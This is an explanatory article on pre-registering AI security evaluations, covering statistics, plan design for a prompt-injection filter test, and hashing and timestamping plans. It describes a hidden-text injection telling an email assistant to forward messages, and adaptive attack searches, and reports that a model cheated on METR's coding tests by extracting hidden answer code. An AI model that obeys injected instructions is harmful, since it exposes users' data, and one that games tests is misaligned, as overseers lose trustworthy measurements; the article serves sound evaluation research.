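# Pre-registering AI security evaluations: timestamps, changes to the plan and withdrawn designs

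## What pre-registration is and why AI security studies use it

Pre-registration means writing a dated record of a study's questions, methods and analysis before anyone knows the results it covers. Medical researchers have registered clinical trials in public databases since around 2000, and psychologists began pre-registering studies after 2011. Some AI security researchers now do it too, mostly in small studies. Their experiments measure how often attacks on language models work, how much a defence helps, and whether AI agents (models that can act through tools such as email or a file system) stay within their permissions.

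### A filter tested against prompt injection

Suppose a company runs a language-model assistant that reads incoming email and drafts replies. An attacker sends a message containing a line, in white type on a white background, that tells the assistant to forward the last ten emails to a given address. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as its user's instructions and may act on it. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. The company's security team writes a filter that removes suspicious commands from each email before the model receives it, and needs to find out whether the filter helps.

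The obvious experiment is to write 100 malicious emails and run each one through the assistant twice, once with the filter off and once with it on. A judge then decides whether each attempt worked. The judge may be a person, a program that checks whether an email was actually sent, or a second language model that grades the transcript. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated scoring rule. If 40 of the emails work without the filter and 15 work with it, the rate falls from 40% to 15%.

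How much that drop means depends on decisions that the two percentages don't show. A strict judge counts only emails that were sent, while a lenient one also counts forwarding drafts that the assistant never sent. The 100 malicious emails may also all follow a familiar pattern, whereas a real attacker who learned about the filter would keep rewording the command until it passed, perhaps as a polite remark about office procedure. This would be an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. A filter that does well on a stock list of attacks may do much worse against an adaptive one.

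Pre-registration requires the team to settle these decisions first. The team writes a plan that names the model, the emails, the judge and the comparison that will count, and gets a timestamp as evidence that the file existed by a given time. The timestamp often covers a hash of the file (usually SHA-256), a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The version in force when the team produces its data is the registered plan. If the team spots a mistake in the judge's instructions and records a dated correction before seeing any data that the correction affects, the correction is an amendment and the older version becomes a superseded plan. If the team had meant to test emails in French as well and then drops the idea, that is a withdrawn decision. Any difference between the registered plan and what the team ran, analysed or reported is a deviation. Audits in psychology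 suggest that most registered studies contain at least one.

Readers can use the plan to tell confirmatory analyses, which test what the team fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which the team chose after seeing data. Suppose the team notices afterwards that the filter works well on short emails and badly on long ones. The team should report this, and it may be the study's most useful finding. But the data that suggested the pattern can't also serve as an independent test of it, so someone needs to check it on new emails.

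Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) argued in *Psychology's Renaissance* that a registered plan leaves researchers free to explore and only lets readers see where they did. They were answering some psychologists' fear that registration would stifle this sort of discovery. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that people often equate "confirmatory" with "planned", although an analysis can be one without being the other. For security work, it is enough to use the labels in the narrow sense, which concerns only when an analysis was chosen.

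### From clinical trials to machine learning

Pre-registration began in medicine as a remedy for selective reporting. The United States Congress passed a law requiring trial registration in 1997, and the National Institutes of Health opened the public register ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, according to the register's *History, Policies, and Laws*. A rule from the journals persuaded researchers to register. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that from 1 July 2005 they would consider only registered trials, as the National Academies record. Registration had to come before the first patient enrolled. *Clinical trial registration* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect.

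Psychologists took up pre-registration after embarrassing results in their own field. In 2011 the field's most prestigious social-psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that purported to show people responding to future events. The same year, *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how ordinary methods could yield such findings. The researchers had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, analysed the data with standard techniques, and obtained a statistically significant result that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, going by birth dates. The data were real, but the researchers had decided after looking at them what to measure, what to control for and when to stop. They called such choices researcher degrees of freedom, and exploiting them until something turns out significant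 later became known as p-hacking. Registration became easy at about the same time. The Open Science Framework, a platform where researchers can lock and date their plans, appeared in 2012, and AsPredicted, which uses a form of eight short questions, followed in December 2015. Nelson and colleagues counted 1,631 people who completed an AsPredicted form in its first 14 months.

Machine learning researchers have tried a stricter version. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a workshop on 11 December 2020 for which authors submitted papers without experimental results. Reviewers judged the argument and the experimental protocol, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. The motive, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, was that reviewers reward researchers who beat the best existing score, failures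 go unpublished, and other groups unknowingly repeat them. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers, including a study of adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs altered to make a model err) in a simulated cerebellum. A second workshop, which Albanie, Henriques and colleagues describe in *The pre-registration workshop*, took place on 13 December 2021.

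There seems to have been no third. NeurIPS has since backed a different remedy, an official track for papers on reproducibility, announced in *MLRC 2026*. Review before results continues elsewhere in computing. The software-maintenance conference ICSME ran such a track again in September 2026. According to ICSME's *Call for Registrations*, the track aims to prevent authors from inventing hypotheses after seeing their results.

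The workshops used "pre-registration" for what is more exactly called a registered report, in which reviewers approve a plan and the journal or conference commits to publishing the outcome. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), which weighs the case for and against in language-processing research, notes that the two get mixed up and assumes peer review throughout. Plain pre-registration needs no reviewer. In *Preregistration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) offered a light template that a researcher can fill in alone. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) did without a registry as well. Its plans are plain text files committed to a public code repository before each pilot.

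Under the light form of pre-registration, nobody commits to publishing a registered study that fails. An undated forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposed addressing this by linking a register of protocols to a venue that accepts negative results.

### What repeated analysis does to an error rate

The statistical case for all this rests on a short calculation. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% error rate: if the filter in fact does nothing, a test will still declare an effect one time in twenty, by chance. The probability that a single test avoids this mistake is 0.95. If the team runs k independent tests, the probability that all of them avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, and so the chance of at least one false positive is

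1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests at the 5% level and 40% for ten, and it passes one half at fourteen. A team that runs ten such tests on a worthless filter and reports only the best one therefore has a 40% chance of publishing a significant result, still with a stated error rate of 5%.

Reporting only the best result also exaggerates the size of the effect. Suppose again that a filter does nothing, so attacks succeed 40% of the time with or without it, and that a team makes 100 fresh attempts in each condition. Chance alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the team repeats the whole comparison ten times and reports the most favourable result, the reported reduction will average about 11 points.

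Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so they are not independent, and the formula overstates their combined false-positive rate. Simmons and colleagues measured the difference by simulating 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed. Testing two related outcomes and their average gave a false positive in 9.5% of cases, compared with 14% under the formula for three independent tests. But researchers usually have more than one kind of choice in their analysis. When the simulated researcher could also add ten observations per condition if the first result was not significant, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

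A team can correct for running ten tests, for instance by using a significance threshold of 0.5% for each, which brings the overall error rate back to just under 5%. Anyone making or checking this correction has to know how many tests there were, which a registered plan states.

Statisticians disagree about whether it matters that a hypothesis came before the data. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, argues that it does. On this view, a result supports a claim only if the procedure would probably have produced a weaker result had the claim been false, and a procedure that searches for the best of ten outcomes fails that condition. Many Bayesian statisticians hold instead that the same data provide the same evidence whether the hypothesis came before or after them. The dispute matters less here than it might, because it concerns data that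 the reader can see. A team that reports only one of ten comparisons has withheld the other nine, which undermines the inference on either view.

### Cheap runs that leave no trace

Experiments on the behaviour of language models lack two restraints found in other research, according to Vaccaro (2026) in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. A psychologist who wants to try a tenth version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more people. Conventional machine-learning research is cheap to repeat, but a fixed test set and a standard metric limit what researchers can vary. With a language model, another run takes seconds and costs cents, and the researcher can change the model, the prompt wording, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), the number of retries, the treatment of refusals and the judge.

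In the filter test, three models, four collections of attack emails, three temperatures, two judges and two ways of counting refusals make 144 possible experiments. Running all of them, with 200 attempts each at a cent per attempt, would cost $288. The paper would describe one experiment without mentioning the other 143.

Vaccaro tested this on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. An author could have reported that language models anchor as people do, that they don't, or that they do the reverse. An author could even have picked three models from different families that agreed and presented the agreement as a robustness check. The simulation didn't involve attacks, so it doesn't show how much an attack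 success rate would vary. But security testers have to choose most of the same settings, and there is no obvious reason why those choices would matter less in their tests.

How a researcher scores an outcome can affect the result as much as anything in the experiment. Hofman and colleagues give an example from predicting how many times users will share a social-media post. With the same data and model specification, predictions of whether a post would reach ten shares were close to 100% accurate, because hardly any posts do, while predictions of the actual number of shares explained about 35% of the variation. Similarly, a lenient judge and a strict one can produce very different attack success rates.

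Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from low costs in 2023. They saw little to gain from registering an experiment that takes half a minute and costs a dollar. They are partly right, because a sceptic can rerun a cheap experiment with fresh attacks, and an effect that came from chance will tend to disappear. But someone has to rerun it, and Vaccaro doubts that reviewers working to a deadline will. Published code is similarly limited, since it lets others reproduce the final experiment's numbers but doesn't show how many other versions the authors tried. Vaccaro therefore asks for that history too in the template for a registered plan.

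### Claims that something can happen and claims about how often

Some security claims hardly need pre-registration. For example, one email that gets past a filter and makes the assistant forward private messages is enough to show that the filter can be bypassed, provided that other people can reproduce the result. This holds however many emails the tester tried and however often they changed methods.

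Mayo uses a forensic example to explain why. A DNA match to a crime-scene sample is good evidence even when investigators find it by searching a database of thousands of people, which resembles data dredging, because a false match is extremely improbable for any one person. Mayo does not discuss AI, but the same reasoning applies to attacks as long as the judge almost never reports a success that didn't happen. A program that checks the outbox is probably reliable enough, but a language-model judge that mislabels 1% of failures as successes would report about 30 false bypasses over 3,000 failed attempts. The tester should therefore run the winning email again and confirm that the private messages arrived at the attacker's address.

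Pre-registration helps most with claims about how often something happens, such as "this filter lowers the attack success rate" or "model A is safer than model B". The frequency depends on which attacks the testers ran, which version of the model they tested, and how they scored the results. Someone with an interest in the answer can adjust each of these, often without noticing. Researchers who propose a new defence may spend weeks tuning it and only an afternoon on the older defence they compare it with, a bias that Hofman and colleagues describe in machine learning generally.

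Researchers who publish attacks also report rates, and can inflate them in their own ways. Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries. If the scoring rule allows ten independent tries per target and counts the target as broken when any one succeeds, the attack success rate becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Both figures are correct and may be worth knowing, since a real attacker can often try again. A reader who sees only the 40% figure needs to know whether the researchers chose ten tries before or after seeing the single-try result.

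Although one successful attack shows that a defence can be broken, no number of failures can rule that out, so the value of the claim "we could not break this defence" depends entirely on how hard the testers tried. People testing their own defence have little reason to try very hard. Adaptive attacks are harder to pre-register, because tuning an attack means looking at results and changing course, which pre-registration seems to forbid. The team can still let the attacker improvise if it registers the limits of the search: how many attempts or hours the attacker gets, what counts as a success, and when the search stops.

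## What the plan has to fix before the first run

A registered plan restrains researchers only where it is specific. If the email team writes that it will test the filter on current models, it can test five models, report results for three and still claim to have followed the plan. Before the first run, the team needs to settle every choice that could affect the result and that it might later want to change.

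### The choices open to a researcher

Vaccaro lists 31 such choices for experiments on language models, in seven groups. For each group, the right-hand column of the table adds a way the email team could use those choices, knowingly or not, to make its filter look better.

| Group | Choices in Vaccaro's catalogue | How the email team could misuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, settings such as temperature, computing budget, fine-tuned or base model | Switch models after the filter fails on the first one |
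| Surroundings | Memory, tools and sandbox, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing and batching of requests | Clear the assistant's memory between emails only if that lowers the rate |
| Prompts | Wording, worked examples, length of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Reword the assistant's instructions until the filter shows a benefit |
| Design | Tasks, test items, samples per condition | Drop the kinds of email that get past the filter |
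| Responses | Coding rules, refusals, validity criteria, retries | Retry garbled replies in one condition only |
| Analysis | Outcome, aggregation, statistical test, covariates, number of metrics, exclusions | Count sent emails or drafts, whichever looks better |
| Reporting | Selective reporting, exploration presented as planned, undisclosed pilots | Leave out the pilot in which the filter made no difference |

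Vaccaro's anchoring simulation varied only a few of these. It combined nine models from three families, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 experiments. Each experiment produced an anchoring index, where zero means the anchor had no effect. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6, while the simulation's scores ranged from below zero to above 1.

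This range probably overstates what a careful author could report without being challenged, because each of the 2,430 experiments used a single question. Most researchers would average over several, which would remove some of the extremes. But an author who averaged over all five questions would still have 486 experiments to choose from.

Vaccaro proposes a template for writing these choices down. Researchers using it give exact model identifiers, settings and limits on tokens and retries. They copy every prompt word for word, because small changes in format can shift a model's behaviour. If they plan to check a result on several models, they list all of them beforehand and report all of them afterwards. They may let a pilot decide a later step if they write the rule first. For example, the rule could be to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if the model gets fewer than 20% of items right.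 They also confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

Researchers also use the template to record their pilot testing: how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the prompt that gave the expected answer. Vaccaro offers this record in reply to the objection that researchers can try many designs first and register the one that worked best. A dishonest researcher can still falsify the record, but it is useful, especially in security, where people usually develop a defence by attacking it repeatedly.

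Critics can also object that any single registered experiment is an arbitrary choice from thousands of possible ones. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests researchers register a set of models and prompts, together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For a defence, the worst case is often the natural choice, since a real attacker will look for the weakest configuration.

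### The attacker and the system under attack

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information and resources. If two studies differ on any of these, comparing their rates may be like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

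The email team therefore has to decide what its attacker knows. The attacker might be unaware of the filter, might have read its rules, or might own a copy and test many emails against it. The plan should define the attacker's budget just as precisely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts that get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, found that the ranking of attacks reversed when the researchers changed the budgets of two of them. It also warns that two attackers can get the same number of responses from the target but use very different amounts of computation, because one may call other models far more often. The budget should cover those calls too. For a fair baseline, the study recommends repeating the unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed to try.

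On the defender's side, the plan has to specify the exact model, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Vaccaro asks for the version, the date of access and, for downloadable models, a hash of the file. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also ask which safeguards were active. If the model's provider already screens for injected commands, the team will measure its own filter on top of the provider's. The plan also has to list the assistant's tools, because an assistant that can only draft emails can't forward anything, however badly the filter works.

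Public reports of evaluations rarely contain this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. A team that records these details in its plan can copy them into its paper.

### What counts as a success

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful attacks. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that most of these were refusals that quoted the harmful request, and the scoring program had flagged them because of the quoted words. They estimate that the simple pattern-matching judges included with most such tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses.

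Suppose the email team uses such a judge, and the filter really lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 15%. With the filter off, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54%. With the filter on, it will be 0.9 × 15% + 0.3 × 85% = 39%. The measured benefit is 15 percentage points instead of the true 25, and both measured rates are far too high.

Repeated attempts make even a good judge's results unreliable. If a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and the team counts a target as broken when the judge marks any of 25 attempts as a success, the team will count about 22% of unbroken targets as broken (1 − 0.99²⁵). The plan should therefore state the judge's version and instructions, how the team will measure the judge's errors on human-labelled examples, and who settles disagreements.

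The plan also needs rules for handling refusals and malformed outputs. If 100 attempts give 15 successes, 65 clear failures and 20 garbled replies, the attack success rate is 15% when the team counts garbled replies as failures and 19% when it excludes them. Retrying them may give a different rate again. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but the team should choose one before seeing which condition produced more garbled replies.

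The test should also separate the attack's effect from things the model does anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that detect injected instructions, ran the attacks on target models to see which ones worked. It then ran the same documents without the injection and subtracted the rate at which the behaviour still appeared.

### How scoring moved METR's estimate from 11 hours to 270

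A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much one scoring rule can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave it more than 100 coding tasks. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result is a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

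GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

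Discarding the disputed attempts was not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. That is why the interval became so wide.

METR had a standing rule, so it could not just choose the estimate it liked. It published all three estimates and called none of them a robust measurement. Fixing a rule in advance stops a team from picking the result it prefers, but it does not make the estimate less fragile. A plan can deal with this by naming one rule for the main result and registering the others as checks on it. The plan should also say how the team will detect cheating, since METR found that its estimate depended on detection as well as scoring. Security tests of agents face the same problem when an agent reaches a planted secret through a fault in the test software instead of through the attack.

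### Registering an attack that nobody has written yet

For an adaptive attack, the plan fixes the search procedure but not the wording of the emails. It specifies who or what writes the emails, which examples the attacker starts from, what feedback the attacker gets after each attempt, and when the search ends.

Recent studies show the level of detail required. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the search starts from the plain injected instruction, which counts as the first query. It ends when the attack succeeds, the attacker has used up the query budget, or the model that rewrites the attack produces no new candidates. *SecPO* (2026) uses a search of 30 rounds with eight candidates each, 240 in all, and includes a rule for when the attacking model returns an empty prompt. Without such a rule, the researchers could restart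 the search, which would give the attacker extra attempts outside the budget. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) defines success for each case before testing any injection on it.

The attacker's query budget can decide the conclusion. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. In the same study, a ready-made collection of attack strategies helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one. A plan should therefore specify what the attacker knows at the start and whether it may keep notes from one case to the next. If it may, the attacker is better informed in later cases, so the order of the cases affects the result.

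The plan needs a similar description of human attackers, including their number, skill and hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from a pool of known techniques and 500 assembled by experts. Against the model Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert ones succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Even with the model and threshold fixed, a plan that specified only "we will combine known techniques" would have allowed either result.

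The team also needs two sets of cases. On the development set, the builders can patch the filter and the attackers can practise as much as they like. The team then freezes the filter and the search procedure and runs them once on a test set that nobody has used. The attacker still improvises on each test case, within the budget. If the builders patch the filter after seeing a test attack, the test set becomes a second development set and the team needs new test cases. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a study of how AI agents report their own actions, kept the two sets apart by running its second-phase pilot on material outside the 100 pairs of logs it had frozen for the test.

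A test fixed in advance can still be weak. *SearchInject* (2026) fixed all its malicious web pages before the final evaluation of a defence for AI search, but notes that it tried no attack designed against that defence. Such attacks can change the results a great deal. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that caught every standard attack in one benchmark but missed 66% after they tuned the attack against it.

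### How many attempts are enough

Suppose 15 attacks on the filter all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 15 failures would be (1 − p)¹⁵. This chance is still about 5% when p is 18%, so by the usual 95% standard the team can't rule out a success rate of about 18%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives an approximate upper limit of 20%.

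To exclude a success rate of 1%, the team needs n failed attempts, with n large enough that 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives this number as 299. Excluding 0.1% would take about 3,000. These numbers apply only if every attempt fails. If one succeeds, the team needs 473 attempts in total to exclude 1%, so the team should state in the plan whether it would stop at 299 or continue.

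All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but repeats of the same prompt are not. If an email fails because the filter recognises its opening phrase, it will probably fail the next 19 times too. At temperature zero a model gives almost the same reply each time, so repetition adds hardly any information. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per email and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 attempts made by running 60 emails five times each are worth about 100 independent ones. If all 300 fail, the result excludes only success rates above 3%.

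Counting repeated runs on the same target as independent can make a result look more significant than it is. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Fly That Stopped*, studied automated penetration testing, in which a program attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The study compared two schedulers, which choose the program's next action, by how often each repeated an earlier combination of tool and web address. The pilot used four targets with three random seeds each, where a seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. The new scheduler repeated itself less in all nine pairs that differed, which gives p = 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. But on three of the four targets, the results were the same for every seed. Counting each target once left three pairs and p = 0.125, which is not significant. Moutesidis then used the target as the unit of analysis in both later stages,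 as the pilot's plan required.

Adaptive attacks are an extreme case because each attempt builds on the last. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on a defence that checks the model's output. If the attacks were independent trials, the rule of three would put the true leak rate below 0.02%, but they weren't, because the attacker developed its strategies over hundreds of rounds. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an entire adaptive search as a single trial with its own budget, and security testers would benefit from doing the same.

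This would leave far fewer trials, though each could provide more evidence. In Kaur's example, which uses illustrative percentages, an attack campaign breaks a weak defence 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the defence is strong rather than weak by nine. Getting the same evidence from stock prompts would take roughly 4,400 failed attempts if they succeeded 0.1% of the time against the weak defence and half as often against the strong one. If a campaign succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence about which defence it faced. The email team should therefore show that its attacker can break the assistant with the filter off before treating failures with the filter on as evidence that the filter works.

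### From a measurement to a verdict

A filter can fail by missing attacks or by damaging harmless emails, and a plan needs a measure for each. Some researchers report only the area under the curve, which summarises how well a detector ranks attacks above clean text. Jia and colleagues tested a detector that scored 0.92 out of 1 on this measure but flagged 89% of the clean texts in the same benchmark, which would make it unusable on a real inbox.

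The plan should then name one primary measure, the statistical test and the result that would count as success. The safest way to write this decision rule is as a formula or code. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) fixed the decision rule for one of its hypotheses in algebra before any of its compressed models existed. The rule should also allow for an "inconclusive" result, or the team will have to call weak data a yes or a no.

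Moutesidis required at least five targets on which the two schedulers differed, because with four, even a unanimous result gives p = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, which misses the 5% threshold. In the first confirmatory stage, seven of nine targets tied. The other two favoured the new scheduler, but two were too few for a verdict under the rule.

Authors can also state beforehand what each verdict would mean, which makes a bad result hard to explain away. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. If these defences withstand a strong attacker who knows their rules, that supports the field's confidence in them. If they fail as earlier defences did, the published success figures have not been measuring security.

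### Freezing the code and voiding bad runs

Even a careful plan leaves gaps that the analysis code has to fill, such as how to treat ties or missing cases. Moutesidis therefore recorded the analysis code's hash before each registered run, along with the versions of the testing software and models. The experiments ran from a copy fixed at that version, or while changes were banned, so that ongoing development could not alter them. The analysis ran once on the raw data, and Moutesidis kept whatever it printed.

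Other researchers have the software enforce the freeze. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the analysis stopped if any listed file no longer matched its hash. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) went further by blocking data collection unless the code ran unmodified from the registered version. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* rechecked the freeze before each stage and used a hash to link each verdict to the text the judge had read. Researchers could remove these checks from their own software, so the checks mainly protect honest researchers against accidents.

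A plan should also list the faults that void a run, whatever the result. People look harder for faults in a run that disappoints them, and they are less free to do so if the list is written in advance. In an early experiment by Moutesidis, a missing software component produced about 777 errors for a tool that never reached any target, and these errors were included in the study's measure. Later plans required checks for errors and missing web addresses, and a stop after three failures of the test environment. Moutesidis applied the stop rule when a program updated itself partway through a run, then discarded the affected results, switched off the updater and resumed.

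In the last stage, two of the ten targets failed these checks. Both were slow, error-prone targets of the same type, so the result is weak evidence about that type. On the other eight, the new scheduler did better in six and tied in two, which gives p = 0.0156. But the frozen code still required ten targets and printed "incomplete pairs" as its verdict. Moutesidis reported both the output and the conflict. A trial run on invented data with a few missing cases would probably have exposed the problem before the freeze.

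### A filled-in plan for the email filter

The plan below uses 200 test cases. If the filter lowers the success rate from 40% to 15%, and few attacks work only with the filter on, the 95% interval would extend about 7 percentage points either side of the measured reduction, compared with about 9 for 100 cases. In a real plan, the team would attach the files and write out the identifiers and hashes that the table only mentions.

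| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the filter protect the assistant against an attacker who knows its rules? |
| Attacker | One named model writes the emails. It has read the filter's rules and sees the assistant's replies. It gets 25 attempts per case. |
| Assistant | Exact model version and access dates; temperature 0.7; at most 2,000 output tokens; hash of the filter; provider's safeguards at their default settings |
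| Prompts and tools | Full text attached. The assistant can read and send email in a sandbox with invented data. |
| Cases | 40 for development and 200 for the test, with no shared emails or attacker goals. Nobody runs a test case before the freeze. |
| Search | Start from a stock email and revise it after each failure. Clear the attacker's notes between cases. Stop at the first success or after 25 attempts. Run the same search with the filter off. |
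| Success | A program finds at least one private email at the attacker's test address. Drafts do not count. |
| Refusals and garbled replies | Each counts as a failed attempt and uses up one of the 25. The team also reports them separately. |
| No reply from the provider | Retry twice, then mark the case as missing and drop it from both conditions. |
| Primary measure | Percentage of cases broken with the filter off, minus the percentage broken with it on |
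| Second measure | Number of 500 clean emails that the filter alters |
| Test | 95% interval from resampling whole cases 10,000 times |
| Stopping rule | Run all 200 cases in both conditions, and compute no results before the end. |
| Verdict | Useful: the whole interval lies above 10 points and the filter alters at most 10 clean emails. Not useful: the whole interval lies below 10 points, or the filter alters more than 10. Inconclusive: anything else. |
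| Void the run if | The model version changes; the filter's log lacks any email; more than 10 cases are missing; or fewer than 8 of 10 emails known to work succeed with the filter off. |
| Analysis code | Hash recorded after a trial on invented data with missing cases |
| Pilot record | Twelve versions of the attacker's prompt, two models and three revisions of the filter, all on development cases |
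| Exploratory | Results by length and language of email |

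## What a timestamp proves and how to make one

A timestamp stops the email team from rewriting its plan after the test and presenting the new version as the original. How well this works depends on who set the date and whether the team could have changed it.

### Hashing a plan and checking the hash

Most computers come with a program that calculates SHA-256 hashes. The team runs it on the finished plan and gets a hash of 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, however long the plan is. Anyone who runs the program on an identical file gets the same hash, but changing "25 attempts" to "26 attempts" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash.

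The team publishes the hash and keeps the file. When the team later releases the plan, a reader downloads it, calculates its hash and compares that with the published one. A match shows that the reader has the same file that the team hashed. The file has to stay exactly the same, because even an extra space at the end of a line changes the hash. Some word processors alter a document's hidden data on every save, so plain text is the safest format.

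Readers also need instructions for checking a plan against its hash. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tests models on alternative laws of physics, lists which version of each plan to fetch and which hash to expect. Each plan's header also contains its hash. In practice a file can't hold a hash of its entire contents, because inserting the hash would change them. A hash in the header works only if the calculation leaves out that line, and readers have to know to leave it out. Storing the hash in a separate file avoids the problem.

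The published hash should be complete. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) printed only the first eight characters of its hashes and kept the originals in a separate index. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations. A dishonest author could rewrite a plan and then add spaces until the first eight characters of its hash matched the old ones. A graphics card could do this in seconds, whereas matching all 64 characters would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

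As *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) explains, a hash proves that a document has not changed since someone hashed it, but not when that was. Printing the hash in the final paper shows outsiders only that the plan is at least as old as the paper, and by then the results existed too. For example, *What Does a Harness Repair?* gives the full hash of a plan that the researchers froze at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only their private repository records that time. To prove that a plan came before the results, researchers need someone else to timestamp the hash before the results exist.

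### A signed date from a timestamp authority

One way to get a timestamp is to ask a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs hashes together with the current time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the standard procedure in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, known as RFC 3161.

The team sends the authority the hash of its plan and the name of the hashing method, so the authority never sees the plan. The team can add a random number that the authority must send back, to show that the reply is fresh. The authority adds a serial number and the time from its own clock, signs everything with a private key that it uses only for timestamps, and returns the result as a small file called a token. The team should check at once that the token contains the right hash, a plausible time and a valid signature.

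Years later, a reader can hash the released plan, compare the result with the hash in the token, and check the token's signature against the authority's public certificate. The reader should also check whether the authority has revoked that certificate.

The reader has to trust the authority's clock and its control of the key. If someone steals the key, they can produce tokens with false dates, and readers can no longer trust any token that the key signed. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of its tokens, which may help separate genuine ones from forgeries, or that the requester get tokens from two different authorities. Keys also weaken with age, so anyone who wants a token to last should have it stamped again later.

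The standard forbids authorities from naming the requester in the token, so the token alone shows that somebody had the plan by that time, but not who. The team should therefore put its members' names in the plan.

### Combining hashes and anchoring them in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps, a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, avoids relying on a single authority. It uses Bitcoin's public record of payments, which thousands of computers store. The network adds a new block of payments about every ten minutes, and each block contains an approximate time and the hash of the block before it. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo that block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

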